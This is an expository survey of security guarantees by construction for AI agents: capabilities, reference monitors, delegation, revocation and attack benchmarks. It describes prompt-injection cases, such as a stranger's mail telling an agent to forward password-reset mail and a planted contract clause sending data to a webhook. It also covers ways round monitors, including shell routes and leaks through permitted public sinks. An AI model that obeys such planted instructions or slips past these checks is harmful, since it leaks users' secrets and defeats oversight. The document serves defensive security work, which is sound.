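# Security guarantees by construction for AI agents: credentials, spending and delegated authority

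## What a guarantee by construction means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. To answer mail, pay bills or repair code for someone, an agent needs credentials (passwords, API keys or access tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission), often a budget, and authority from that person. A guarantee by construction is a property that the system has because of how its engineers built it. It holds whatever text the model produces, as long as the engineers' stated assumptions are true. For example, neither a careless holder nor a thief can spend more than the balance on a prepaid card, as long as the card company's systems work.

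Operating systems have to run programs that may be hostile, so their designers faced the same problem decades before language models existed, but agents have inherited few of their solutions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks in widely used agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and that 65 were missing, most of them protections. These are their own judgments, published in a preprint, though they tested 25 of them experimentally and had to change only two. They conclude that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

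### The agent loop

The software around the model, called the runtime, sends it the task, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a mail-sending tool with an address and a message. The runtime executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task ends.

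A tool call is only text, and changes nothing outside, until the runtime executes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a system should decide just before execution whether the agent has the authority to act. The paper defines a tool invocation as any request through which the model causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something, so reading a mailbox needs a decision just as sending from it does.

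Credentials, budgets and permissions can each be within the model's reach or outside it. An API key may be in the model's input or in a file the agent can open, or the runtime may keep the key and attach it to a request after approving the request. A budget may be a sentence in the prompt ("spend no more than 50 euros") or a counter at the payment service. Permission may come with the user's login, which covers everything the user may do, or from a separate grant for one task. Nobody will notice a difference between these arrangements while the model behaves well.

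They matter because a single call can involve several parties. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. Such a party is usually called a principal, meaning a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can represent and limit.

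### Three properties

The budget property is that no unit of a budget is spent on two effects, where an effect is any change the agent causes outside the model, such as a payment or a sent message. If U(e) is the set of units spent on effect e, then U(e) and U(e′) must have no member in common whenever e and e′ are different effects. To guarantee this, the system has to remove the units from the budget in the same step in which it approves the effect. If it only checks the balance before each payment, two sub-agents that share 100 euros can both read the balance at the same moment, each approve a payment of 80, and spend 160 in total. Some programming languages can enforce the budget property with an affine value, which a program may use at most once.

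The secrecy property is that no secret reaches an unapproved recipient. To make it exact, the operator lists which classes of data may go to which sinks. A sink is any place an agent can send data, such as an email address, a web address or a file. Every transfer must match an entry in the list. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) write both this rule and a budget into what they call a contract. They limit their version of secrecy to transfers that the software declares as carrying a given class of data, so it does not cover a finding that an agent hides in the wording of a permitted message.

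The tracing property is that every effect leads back through a chain of grants to a principal. In a chain g₀, g₁, …, gₙ, a principal with authority over the resource issues g₀, each later grant is equal to or narrower than the one before it (the rule of attenuation), and gₙ covers the effect. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give the example of Alice, who delegates to Bob, who delegates to Carol, who delegates to Dave. If Dave misuses the resource, Alice knows that the request came through Bob, Bob knows that it came through Carol, and nobody needs a global register of identities. Sharing a password loses this property. If Alice gives Bob her password, the service cannot tell the two apart, and she cannot shut him out without changing the password for herself.

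A chain of grants records who permitted what, but it doesn't establish whether any of those people is legally liable for the damage. A court decides that from the law and from facts about fault and harm that no grant contains. In their draft, Bucci and colleagues argue that an agent that exists for a few minutes can never be the responsible party, and they look instead to whoever set the task or supplied the model. Yet they also find it unfair to blame the person who wrote the prompt, since an innocent prompt can lead an agent to do something unsavoury, and even a perfect record of grants would not remove that difficulty.

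### Instructions, training and detectors

An operator can write a rule into an agent's prompt, such as one that lets it pay only the firms on a list. The model receives the rule as text, alongside every web page and message the agent reads, and may or may not follow it. Li and colleagues tested prompt rules and found that they met none of the three classical requirements for a security check, which are that nothing can bypass it, nothing can tamper with it, and someone can verify it.

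A developer can also train the model to refuse such payments. Training is useful because it makes the model break the rule less often, but a low failure rate on the developer's test cases doesn't limit how often the model will fail when an attacker picks the input. A classifier that looks for attacks has the same weakness. If it catches 99 attempts in 100 and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through. David and colleagues also class checks on a message's meaning as mitigation, which helps shrink the attack surface, and give no theorem about them.

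To guarantee the rule by construction, the operator puts the list of approved payees in the payment service, or in a component in front of it, and has that component refuse payments to anyone else, whatever the model requests. Bucci and colleagues give the simple example of an agent that only needs to check a bank balance, which should not have permission to spend the money.

Training and detection are still useful. A list of approved payees can't stop an agent from paying an approved firm for goods that nobody wanted, so the only remaining safeguard in that case is the model's own judgement. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes permission checks in the software around a coding agent and presents them as a complement to defences inside the model.

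### The confused deputy

The central security fault in this subject is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an example from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. A compiler sat in a directory called SYSX. Its maintainers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was.
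2. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
3. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and opened it.
5. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

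No component malfunctioned, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found each inadequate. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users had a legitimate reason to write there. Checking for the name BILL would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

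His own solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits specified operations on it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output passes it another for the output file. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot pass one to the compiler, and so cannot have the debugging output written there.

An AI agent can be in the same position as the compiler. A user asks an agent to summarise her unread mail, and it holds a token that lets it read her mailbox and send from it. One message, from a stranger, tells the agent to forward the latest password-reset mail to an outside address. The model produces a tool call to do so. The runtime attaches the token, the mail service checks it and finds it valid, and the message goes out. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was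 meant only to read. *AgentCap* (2026) points out that the attack need not bypass any authorisation check.

The stranger corresponds to the user who typed BILL, and the token to the licence for SYSX. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack in these terms, as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human at the top of the chain. They note that an inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

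Purposes are harder to separate in an agent than in Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and for debugging output, so its purposes were distinct even though it had no way to express them. An agent receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence in the same input. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a single planning channel in which all sources have equal influence.

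### References in place of names

Both stories depend on ambient authority, which is permission that a program has because of who runs it, without presenting a specific grant. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises but does not select, and compares it to a building without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone who is allowed through. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by name without choosing a credential to go with the request.

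The object-capability model does away with this by restricting how a program can come to reach anything at all. In the model, objects (programs, or parts of programs, each with private state) affect each other only by sending messages along references that they hold. Mark Miller, in his 2006 thesis *Robust Composition*, lists the ways in which an object, Bob, can come to hold a reference to another, Carol:

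- initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins;
- parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment is the only one with a reference to her;
- endowment: Alice, who holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob and gives him that reference as she does so;
- introduction: Alice holds references to both, and sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol.

The list is complete only if the language or operating system rules out common shortcuts such as forged pointers, access to another object's private state and global variables that any object can change. Knowing Carol's name is not on the list, because a name is data and gives Bob no power to reach her. The model therefore has no ambient authority. It also follows that two groups of objects with no path between them can never become connected, whatever the objects do, which Miller summarises as "only connectivity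 begets connectivity". An auditor can therefore put an upper limit on what Bob could ever affect from the graph of references, without reading Bob's code. This is a considerable advantage when Bob is a language model, because nobody can determine a model's behaviour from its parameters.

In the mail example, the runtime would give the summarising agent only a reference for reading unread messages. The stranger's message can still contain an address, but the agent has no reference for sending mail. If the user later wants to answer someone, the runtime can add a reference that only allows replies to the sender of a given message. The runtime can also revoke references. In the caretaker pattern, which Miller takes from Redell's 1974 work, Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarding object instead of a direct reference to Carol, and keeps the ability to turn the forwarding off. When she does,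 Bob's reference stops working, and so does any copy he passed on.

Miller and colleagues state that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it, since a program that tries every capability it holds on every request will still use the wrong one. An agent that holds one reference to the whole mailbox and another for sending to any address faces the same risk, because the model decides how to combine them and a sentence in a stranger's email can influence that decision.

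The other caution is that a language model can leak secrets in the text it produces. A capability that is just a string of characters can spread wherever data can, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep such strings secret. The natural remedy is for the runtime to keep the real references in its own table and let the model pick an entry by a number that is useless to an outsider, much as a Unix program refers to an open file by a small integer.

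### The reference monitor and what it rests on

Some component has to keep that table and check each request against it. A reference monitor does this from outside the model, checking every protected action before it runs. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) credits the concept to Anderson, along with the requirements that the monitor be tamper-proof, always invoked and verifiable. Checking every access is called complete mediation, a principle the same paper traces to Saltzer and Schroeder.

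Complete mediation is easily lost, because a single unchecked route is enough to bypass it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an agent's file tool refused to write to a file, but the same write succeeded through the shell because the check was only in the file tool. *Causality Laundering* (2026) places its monitor in a separate process that every tool call must pass through, and claims complete mediation on the assumption that the deployment offers no other path. *Kairos* (2026) considers that position too high in the software stack, because a monitor there receives only the actions that the agent declares as tool calls, and instead puts the check where data enters and leaves the host machine.

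Enforcing rules at a lower level of the system also has a drawback. David and colleagues note that a check in the operating system's kernel can block a destination but cannot distinguish, inside an encrypted connection, a web request that reads a page from one that submits a form. A monitor that enforces a rule about reading and submitting must run at a point where that difference is visible.

David and colleagues' central theorem is that, given complete mediation, every run complies with the monitor's rules. They treat a run as a finite sequence of effects, and the monitor admits each effect only if it is within the permitted scope, of an allowed kind, not expressly forbidden, within budget and, if it discloses something, headed for an approved sink. The empty sequence breaks no rule, and each admitted effect keeps the sequence compliant, so by induction the whole run complies. The proof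 requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model is under an attacker's influence, has a backdoor or is deliberately trying to break the rules. One of their examples is a security test limited to 10,000 web requests. The monitor counts the requests that took place, not the ones noted in the agent's plan, so after 9,999 it allows one more and denies the next.

The argument requires a correct monitor. The monitor is part of the trusted computing base, which consists of all the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the mail agent, the base also includes the code that translates a tool call into the event that the monitor checks, the credential store, the operating system that closes off other routes, and the policy itself. It does not include the model. David and colleagues checked their core theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical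 proofs step by step, but they state that Lean verified the reasoning, not the match between the theorem and any deployed system. Their work is a preprint, and anyone relying on the theorem has to establish that match for each installation.

A sound monitor enforces the policy as written, but whether a payment is what the user wanted may depend on an intention that nobody wrote down. *Kairos* concludes that in such cases a monitor that can only allow or deny must err towards either blocking honest work or letting attacks through.

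### One run and two runs

The rule "no unapproved payment" is convenient because it can be checked on a single run. If an agent breaks it, the violation happens at a definite moment, when the forbidden payment goes out, and the record up to that moment proves it. Rules of this form are called safety properties. A monitor can enforce one by keeping the record and stopping the run just before the violation. The budget property is a safety property, and so is the tracing property if the monitor requires the chain of grants before it allows the effect.

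Noninterference is of another form. For secrets, it is the property that changing the secret inputs does not change what an outsider can observe. For untrusted content, it is the property that changing the untrusted inputs does not change the agent's trusted actions. Let A(t, u) be the trusted actions that an agent takes when its trusted inputs are t and its untrusted inputs are u. Noninterference requires that

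A(t, u) = A(t, u′) for every t, u and u′.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for prompt injection. Two runs begin with the same memory and trusted inputs, and only the content the attacker controls may differ.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for less than 150 euros, and it books one for 140 from an approved site. The booking satisfies every rule about single effects. A monitor that checks the booking cannot determine whether a planted review steered the choice, because that depends on what the agent would have booked had the review been different, and the monitor has data from only one run. An engineer can repeat the task with other reviews, and a changed booking would expose interference, but the engineer cannot test every text that an attacker might write. A model that samples its words may also choose differently on identical input,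 so a fair comparison has to hold the random choices fixed.

The same difficulty applies to secrets. An agent that is allowed to send a stranger either "yes" or "no" can leak one bit of a password with each reply, even though each reply is permitted on its own.

Engineers avoid the need for a second run by tracking how information flows through the first. The runtime labels each value to record whether it is secret or comes from an untrusted source, and any value computed from others takes on their labels. The monitor then blocks any attempt to send a value labelled secret to an open sink, or to take a trusted action whose details are labelled untrusted. These checks examine only one run, but they are enough to guarantee the property that compares two runs if the labels follow every route by which one value can influence another, including the choice of whether to act at all.

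The runtime has to be cautious because nobody can tell which words of its input led a model to write a given sentence. It has to label everything the model writes after reading a stranger's email as untrusted, including the account number for the rent that the user asked it to pay in the same session. Full noninterference would go further and forbid the agent to choose the cheaper of two hotels by the prices on their websites, since those prices are untrusted content too. A designer who wants a useful agent has to decide which of its actions may depend on what strangers write.

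## Theorems about delegated authority

An agent often passes parts of its task to other agents. The agent that receives the user's request (the orchestrator) may ask one worker to format a document and another to schedule a meeting, and each worker needs some of the orchestrator's authority. A monitor can ensure that no grant in a chain of delegations is wider than the grant it came from, but it cannot prevent every leak, and a short proof identifies the leaks that remain.

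### Grants and the rules for using them

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, a preprint, describe a reference monitor for agents that delegate to each other. They write a grant as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

where

- h is the holder, the only agent that may use the grant;
- p is the purpose, such as summarising a contract, which can contain narrower purposes such as formatting the summary;
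- L is the set of labels that data may carry if the holder is to move it;
- O is the set of operations, such as reading or transmitting;
- S is the set of sinks;
- d is the number of further levels of delegation that the grant allows;
- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

For each grant the monitor issues a capability, and it keeps a table of which capability each one came from.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor checks that the agent holds the capability, the action's purpose falls within p, the operation is in O, every label on the data is in L, the sink is in S, and neither the capability nor any of its ancestors has been revoked. The monitor denies the action if any check fails.

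Delegation has its own test. An agent with grant G₁ can create a child grant G₂ only if p₂ is within p₁ and

L₂ ⊆ L₁, O₂ ⊆ O₁, S₂ ⊆ S₁ and d₂ < d₁.

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. Depth is a whole number that decreases with each delegation, so a root grant of depth 3 allows at most three delegations in a row.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker. Someone has planted a clause in the contract that tells the reader to send all restrictive covenants to an outside webhook (a web address that accepts data) before formatting. The two agents hold these grants:

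| | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | summarise the contract | format the summary |
| Labels | confidential contract text | confidential contract text |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | transform, transmit |
| Sinks | reply to the user, internal | reply to the user |

Suppose the formatter obeys the clause. It has permission to transmit and to handle confidential text, but the webhook is not among its sinks, so the monitor denies its request to the webhook. The formatter cannot reach the webhook through a helper either, because a child grant that included the webhook would fail the test S₂ ⊆ S₁. The orchestrator could not create such a grant for the same reason. The formatter can still send the summary to the user.

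### The proof and its premises

The safety invariant requires that every action that moves data under a capability cₖ have a chain of capabilities c₀, …, cₖ that starts at a grant from the user. Every capability in the chain must be active when the action runs, every child must be no wider than its parent, and the last grant must cover the action.

The proof is an induction over the trace, which is the sequence of events that the monitor handles. Before any event the table is empty and no data has moved. Four kinds of event can follow:

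1. A trusted component, the adapter, creates a root grant from the user's request. This starts a new chain.
2. An agent delegates. The monitor adds the child only after the delegation test, so a valid chain becomes a longer valid chain.
3. Someone revokes a capability. The monitor marks it and all its descendants as revoked, which removes authority and adds none.
4. An agent proposes an action. The monitor lets it run only if the six conditions hold, and one of them is that the whole chain is active.

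Every action that runs therefore has the chain the invariant requires. Since a subset of a subset is a subset of the original, every sink of cₖ is also a sink of c₀. Even an attacker who controls every agent in the tree cannot send data to a sink outside the user's grant.

The proof assumes nothing about the models, but it assumes that the adapter wrote a sensible root grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this by adding one outside webhook to the root grant, as an engineer might for convenience. The monitor worked exactly as before, and 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. It still blocked the other 15, in which an agent tried to act after revocation. The proof also assumes complete mediation, so the operator has to stop workers from opening their own network connections.

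*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) enforces narrowing slightly differently, by defining an agent's effective authority as the intersection C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ of the unexpired permissions along its chain. If a delegator grants permissions it doesn't have, the intersection excludes them, so they have no effect. Tallam, who writes from a company address, argues that the design is correct but offers no formal proof.

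### What happened under attack

Tran-Truong and colleagues built five office workflows: email, calendar, contracts, code review and customer records. In 45 attacks, they planted instructions in tool output, shared memory or messages between agents to make an agent send data outside, widen a grant or act after revocation. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the attacks and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions.

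These models are small and old, so the rates don't show how often current models would obey. The perfect blocking was expected, because each attack requested something outside an active grant, which a correctly coded monitor must refuse. The result mainly confirms that the code matches the rules.

A longer test let agents exchange messages and retry after being told that the monitor had denied a request. Over 90 runs, half of them under attack, Qwen2.5-7B proposed 102 unsafe actions. In one email task it repeated the forbidden transmission straight after a denial, and the monitor denied it again. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of the 45 with it. All 45 harmless runs finished their task with the monitor in place.

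All nine leaks were in code review. Each of the five workflows had nine attacked runs, so the monitor stopped every leak in the other four workflows and none in code review. In code review, the agent handles an embargoed software vulnerability, and its legitimate output is a repository comment that outsiders can read.

### Why some leaks remain

Proposition 1 of the same paper explains the nine leaks. It applies to any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. If a sink is both authorised and observable from outside, then for any secret, the monitor permits some run that delivers it through that sink.

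The proof compares two messages, an ordinary review comment and one whose text contains the vulnerability. Both have the same holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink, so the monitor must permit both or block both. It has to permit the ordinary comment, which is the agent's job, so it also permits the leak, however carefully it checks the grants.

Labels could not reliably separate the two messages in these tests, because the worker itself declared which labels its data carried, and a compromised worker could declare none. In the paper's recommended design, the email or repository connector assigns the labels, and they stay with the data as agents transform it. Even with accurate labels, a monitor has to allow the comment if the grant clears that label for that sink.

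The paper also compares its monitor, DelegateGuard, with simpler defences on 26 attacks, most of which stayed inside the agent's granted authority. DelegateGuard and a fixed list of approved sinks each let three leaks through. But DelegateGuard denied ten other cases that the fixed list allowed, in which an agent acted after revocation or sent the wrong data to an approved sink.

A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks had to send the secret to the user or an internal record. Tran-Truong and colleagues propose combining capabilities with a content check on public sinks and an explicit, trusted decision about what may become public, but they have not yet built this combination.

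### Macaroons

DelegateGuard needs a central table that every agent can reach. The macaroon, an older credential, enforces narrowing without one. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced it as an improvement on the web cookie, which they describe in their slides as easy to steal and broad in authority. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, such as "read only" or "before noon on Friday", and the service accepts a request only if all of them hold.

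What protects the list is a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash, here the standard function HMAC, turns a key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can feasibly produce the right tag without the key, or work back from the tag to the key. The service has a secret key k and issues a macaroon with identifier id and tag t₀. Each caveat then produces a new tag, with the old tag as its key:

t₀ = HMAC(k, id)

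t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂)

The macaroon consists of id, c₁, c₂ and the last tag, t₂. To check it, the service looks up k, recomputes the chain and compares the result with t₂. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an engineering post from the hosting company Fly.io, implements this check in a few lines of code.

An orchestrator that holds this macaroon can narrow it offline by adding a caveat, c₃. It computes t₃ = HMAC(t₂, c₃), discards t₂ and passes the narrowed macaroon to a worker. The worker can add more caveats but cannot remove c₃ (Hacking, Distributed blog, 2014), because that would require t₂, which t₃ does not reveal. The worker also cannot widen the macaroon by adding a generous caveat, because each caveat is a further condition and the earlier ones still apply.

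*Macaroons Escalated Quickly* explains that checking a macaroon takes the original key, so holders cannot check one themselves. They also cannot withdraw a copy they have passed on. The service can disable every macaroon derived from a given identifier by refusing that identifier, but it has to be online to do so and has no list of the copies in circulation. Tallam classes the macaroon as a bearer credential, which means whoever has it can use it. If a model prints one in a public message, the caveats limit what a thief can do with it but do not identify the thief, unless a caveat ties the macaroon to a particular user or machine. Narrowing a macaroon for a worker also has no effect unless the orchestrator keeps the wider version away from the worker's model.

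### What a monitor has to remember

Revocation is harder to get right than narrowing, partly because it requires more than a list of current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible histories. In the first, an organisation authorises Agent 1, which authorises Agent 2 to export data. In the second, the organisation has also authorised Agent 2 directly. Each agent has the same permissions in both histories. If the organisation then revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 should lose the right to export in the first history but keep it in the second.

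A monitor therefore has to remember who granted what, including grants that currently make no difference. Choi and colleagues prove that, with N agents below the root and one kind of permission, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) situations can be identical in who can reach whom through delegation and still require different decisions later. For ten agents, the monitor must store at least 45 bits that a list of current permissions doesn't contain. The memory it needs grows in proportion to N without revocation and to N² with it. Allowing each agent only one grantor for a given permission reduces the N² to N log N, but forbids backup grants like the one that saved Agent 2.

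These amounts are small for a database, but a language model should not do the bookkeeping. In the paper's test, four open-weight models judged 16 pairs of cases that looked alike but needed opposite answers. Given a short extract from the event history, each model got both answers right in 0 to 2 pairs. With a trusted allow-or-deny decision added to the same extract, each got 15 or 16 pairs right.

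### Authority that outlasts its purpose

DelegateGuard withdraws a grant when someone cancels the task, but an agent often needs a permission for only a few minutes of a task that lasts hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this case in coding agents, using a monitor called PORTICO.

In his running example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It begins with access to one source file, its test and the test command. When it finds that a second file needs a change, it asks for access, and the monitor grants it because the task's written contract lists that file as a possible extension. The agent receives a temporary handle, edits the file and runs the tests. When the tests pass, the monitor cancels the handle. If the agent later tries to use the handle, perhaps because of a planted instruction, the monitor refuses. Only a trusted event, such as the result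 of a test that the monitor launched, can close or extend a grant, so the model cannot do either by claiming that it has finished a step.

Santos-Grueiro shows by induction over the agent's calls that a closed grant is removed before the monitor checks the next call. He compared his system, PORTICO, with one that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed all 10 tasks. PORTICO then refused all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the comparison system allowed all 10. In six scripted cases where the reuse would have changed a file, PORTICO allowed none of the forbidden writes and the comparison system allowed all six. He designed the tests to trigger reuse, so they don't indicate how often an agent would attempt it unprompted.

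Early closure reduced completion on a set of tasks that needed extra access partway through. PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, while a fixed list of permissions completed 180. Some failures came from grants that were too narrow, and others from models that failed to work within the restrictions.

The proof also covers only calls that the monitor has not yet approved. If the monitor approves a write and the tests pass before the write reaches the disk, the write still happens. Santos-Grueiro avoided this by handling one call at a time. A system that runs calls in parallel would have to check the handle again right before each effect.

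### Cancelled tasks that keep running

The gap between approval and effect can be much longer when an agent uses outside services. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured what the stop controls in agent frameworks stop. According to Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), it found work that continued after a cancellation or a timeout. The remedy in *Stop Means Stop* is a gate that refuses effects from a task once someone has cancelled it. Because the gate sits outside the framework, operators can add it to software already in use.

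Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a purchase can still go through after the usual signs that an agent has stopped. The agent has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider when the user cancels. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker that picks it up can turn the reservation into a purchase. The cancellation was only a request to stop, and revoking the token blocked only the routes that check the token again.

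Their protocol aims to establish that one source of authority, the root, can cause no further effects:

1. A central ledger retires the root's current epoch, a version number for its authority. Nobody can now issue or widen a grant under the old epoch.
2. Each service that can carry out an effect installs a fence, after which it rejects every request that relies on the old epoch. If it accepted a request before the fence, it issues a receipt.
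3. Each system accounts for everything that could still carry the old authority, such as queued jobs, timers, tokens and reservations.
4. The protocol matches every message between systems with one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired. Without this step, two systems could both report that they have no work left while a message is on its way from one to the other.
5. A verifier combines the signed reports and returns one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped or undetermined. A timeout never counts as "stopped".

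Zhu and Wang prove that, if the verdict is "stopped", no covered service accepted an effect under the old epoch after its fence, and a receipt exists for every relevant effect accepted before it. The proof requires nine assumptions, including a complete list of the services involved and a working fence at each one. They also prove that if a service can neither list its pending work nor install a fence, no outside observer can always tell whether the old authority is still active, and the only sound verdict is "undetermined". The protocol does not undo effects that happened before the fence, such as a purchase.

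Their experiment tests what difference the fence makes. A separate process scheduled an effect, confirmed its cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway. With cancellation alone, the effect went through in both cases. Retiring the epoch without a fence did not stop it either. With the epoch retired and a fence in place, the service rejected the effect in both cases, and again after a restart. All 17 test cases ran locally with simulated effects, so they don't show which real providers could supply the fences and receipts.

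Shared workers add a complication similar to the one in Choi and colleagues' example. If a worker is serving users A and B when A cancels, shutting it down would interrupt B's work, but leaving it running could let A's unfinished job continue under B's name. The protocol lets a job continue only if B's authority is sufficient on its own, and the job must switch to that authority in a single step without changing what it will do. A job that needed permission from both A and B must stop.

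### Authority that an agent buys

All these proofs cover authority passed down from a user, but an agent with a budget can also acquire authority that nobody granted. The preprint *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price is correct, the payment is valid and the provider delivers the machine, but it comes with an administrator's credential that can reach outside networks.

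A monitor that examines only a purchase's order, payment and receipt cannot detect this, because two purchases can match in all three and still return different credentials. The reasoning is the same as in Proposition 1, with the credential's power in place of the message's content.

Zhu and Wang propose separating the decision to buy something from the decision to use it. Whatever the provider returns is quarantined in a vault that the agent cannot open. A trusted component then works out from the provider's records what the new credential can do. If it cannot determine some detail, it assumes the most powerful possibility or rejects the credential. The monitor decides whether to activate the credential only after this step. The agent never sees the credential and instead receives a handle that works through a credential broker.

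The decision to activate a credential must also account for everything the agent already holds. A policy might allow the agent to read confidential files or to publish on the web, but not both, and checking each credential separately would miss the combination. Limiting spending cannot replace this check, because an agent limited to one helper could enrol four free ones under four names. A provider may also refund a credential but leave it working, so the monitor continues to count it until someone disables it.

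The paper proves eight safety properties, assuming that the provider's records are authentic and that every use of a new resource passes through the broker. In simulation, the system accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with real software containers, none of 16 unsafe requests started an unauthorised container. A survey of five outside sources, divided into 32 units, found none that supplied all the information needed for activation on its own, so an operator would have to assemble it from several places.

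### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Some agents can rewrite their own code or start modified copies of themselves. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why each copy can obey the narrowing rule while the group exceeds the budget. An agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors, and each inherits a limit of 100. Neither successor has more authority than its parent, but together they can spend 200 units.

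Their protocol divides the authority among the copies. If the parent began with B units and has spent s, the budgets of its n successors must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − s.

A ledger outside the agents disables the parent and activates the successors in one indivisible step. If these were two steps, a crash between them could leave the old and new versions both able to spend. When an operator restores an earlier version of the code, the ledger treats it as a new agent with a new number, even if every byte is the same. A parent that has spent 60 of its 100 units therefore cannot get them back by restoring an earlier version of itself.

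Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody approved, as when one copy can read sensitive data and another can write to an outside address. The protocol requires a single valid grant for the complete action, so the two copies cannot combine their permissions to send the data out. If an operator revokes an ancestor, every descendant loses the authority that depended on it when it next requests an effect, even if it was offline during the revocation. A modified agent cannot approve its own promotion by setting up several certifiers under different names, because the evidence must come from someone outside its control.

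Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that the ledger knows every copy and can establish which agent is making a request, and that each protected effect passes through a trusted broker. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test replays, and they also ran it around one modified agent from each of two public self-modifying systems. The prototype takes the agent's identity from a fixed list of declared identities without authenticating the caller, so a real deployment would have to add authentication.

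## Controlled experiments with agents under attack

A proof about a monitor holds whatever the model does, but it doesn't show how much useful work the agent will still finish or whether the policy covers the attacks the agent will face. Researchers measure both by giving agents ordinary tasks in a simulated office or bank, planting hostile instructions in the data, and counting completed tasks and successful attacks.

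### AgentDojo

Most of these experiments use a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). The agent calls working tools that read and change a simulated inbox, calendar, bank account or team chat. Each of the four suites has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same suite:

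| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each pair, the attacker's instructions sit somewhere the agent is likely to read during the user's task, such as an email or a web page. The benchmark reports three measures:

- task success without an attack;
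- task success under attack;
- attack success, which is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code computes the results from the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated system. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Newer papers report 949 pairs because the workspace suite has grown to 560. The added attacks, which steal data in bulk, came from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified version listed in the US government's data catalogue, and have since become part of the original.

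In the 2024 experiments, the most effective attack was a note that claimed to come from the user, addressed the model by name and described an important task to do first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of the pairs of user task and attack. Debenedetti and colleagues then tried a simple defence: the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted data and loses access to the rest. This reduced attack success to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks require only reading data, while the attacker needs to send or change something. The defence can't help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of the pairs.

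### Planning without reading

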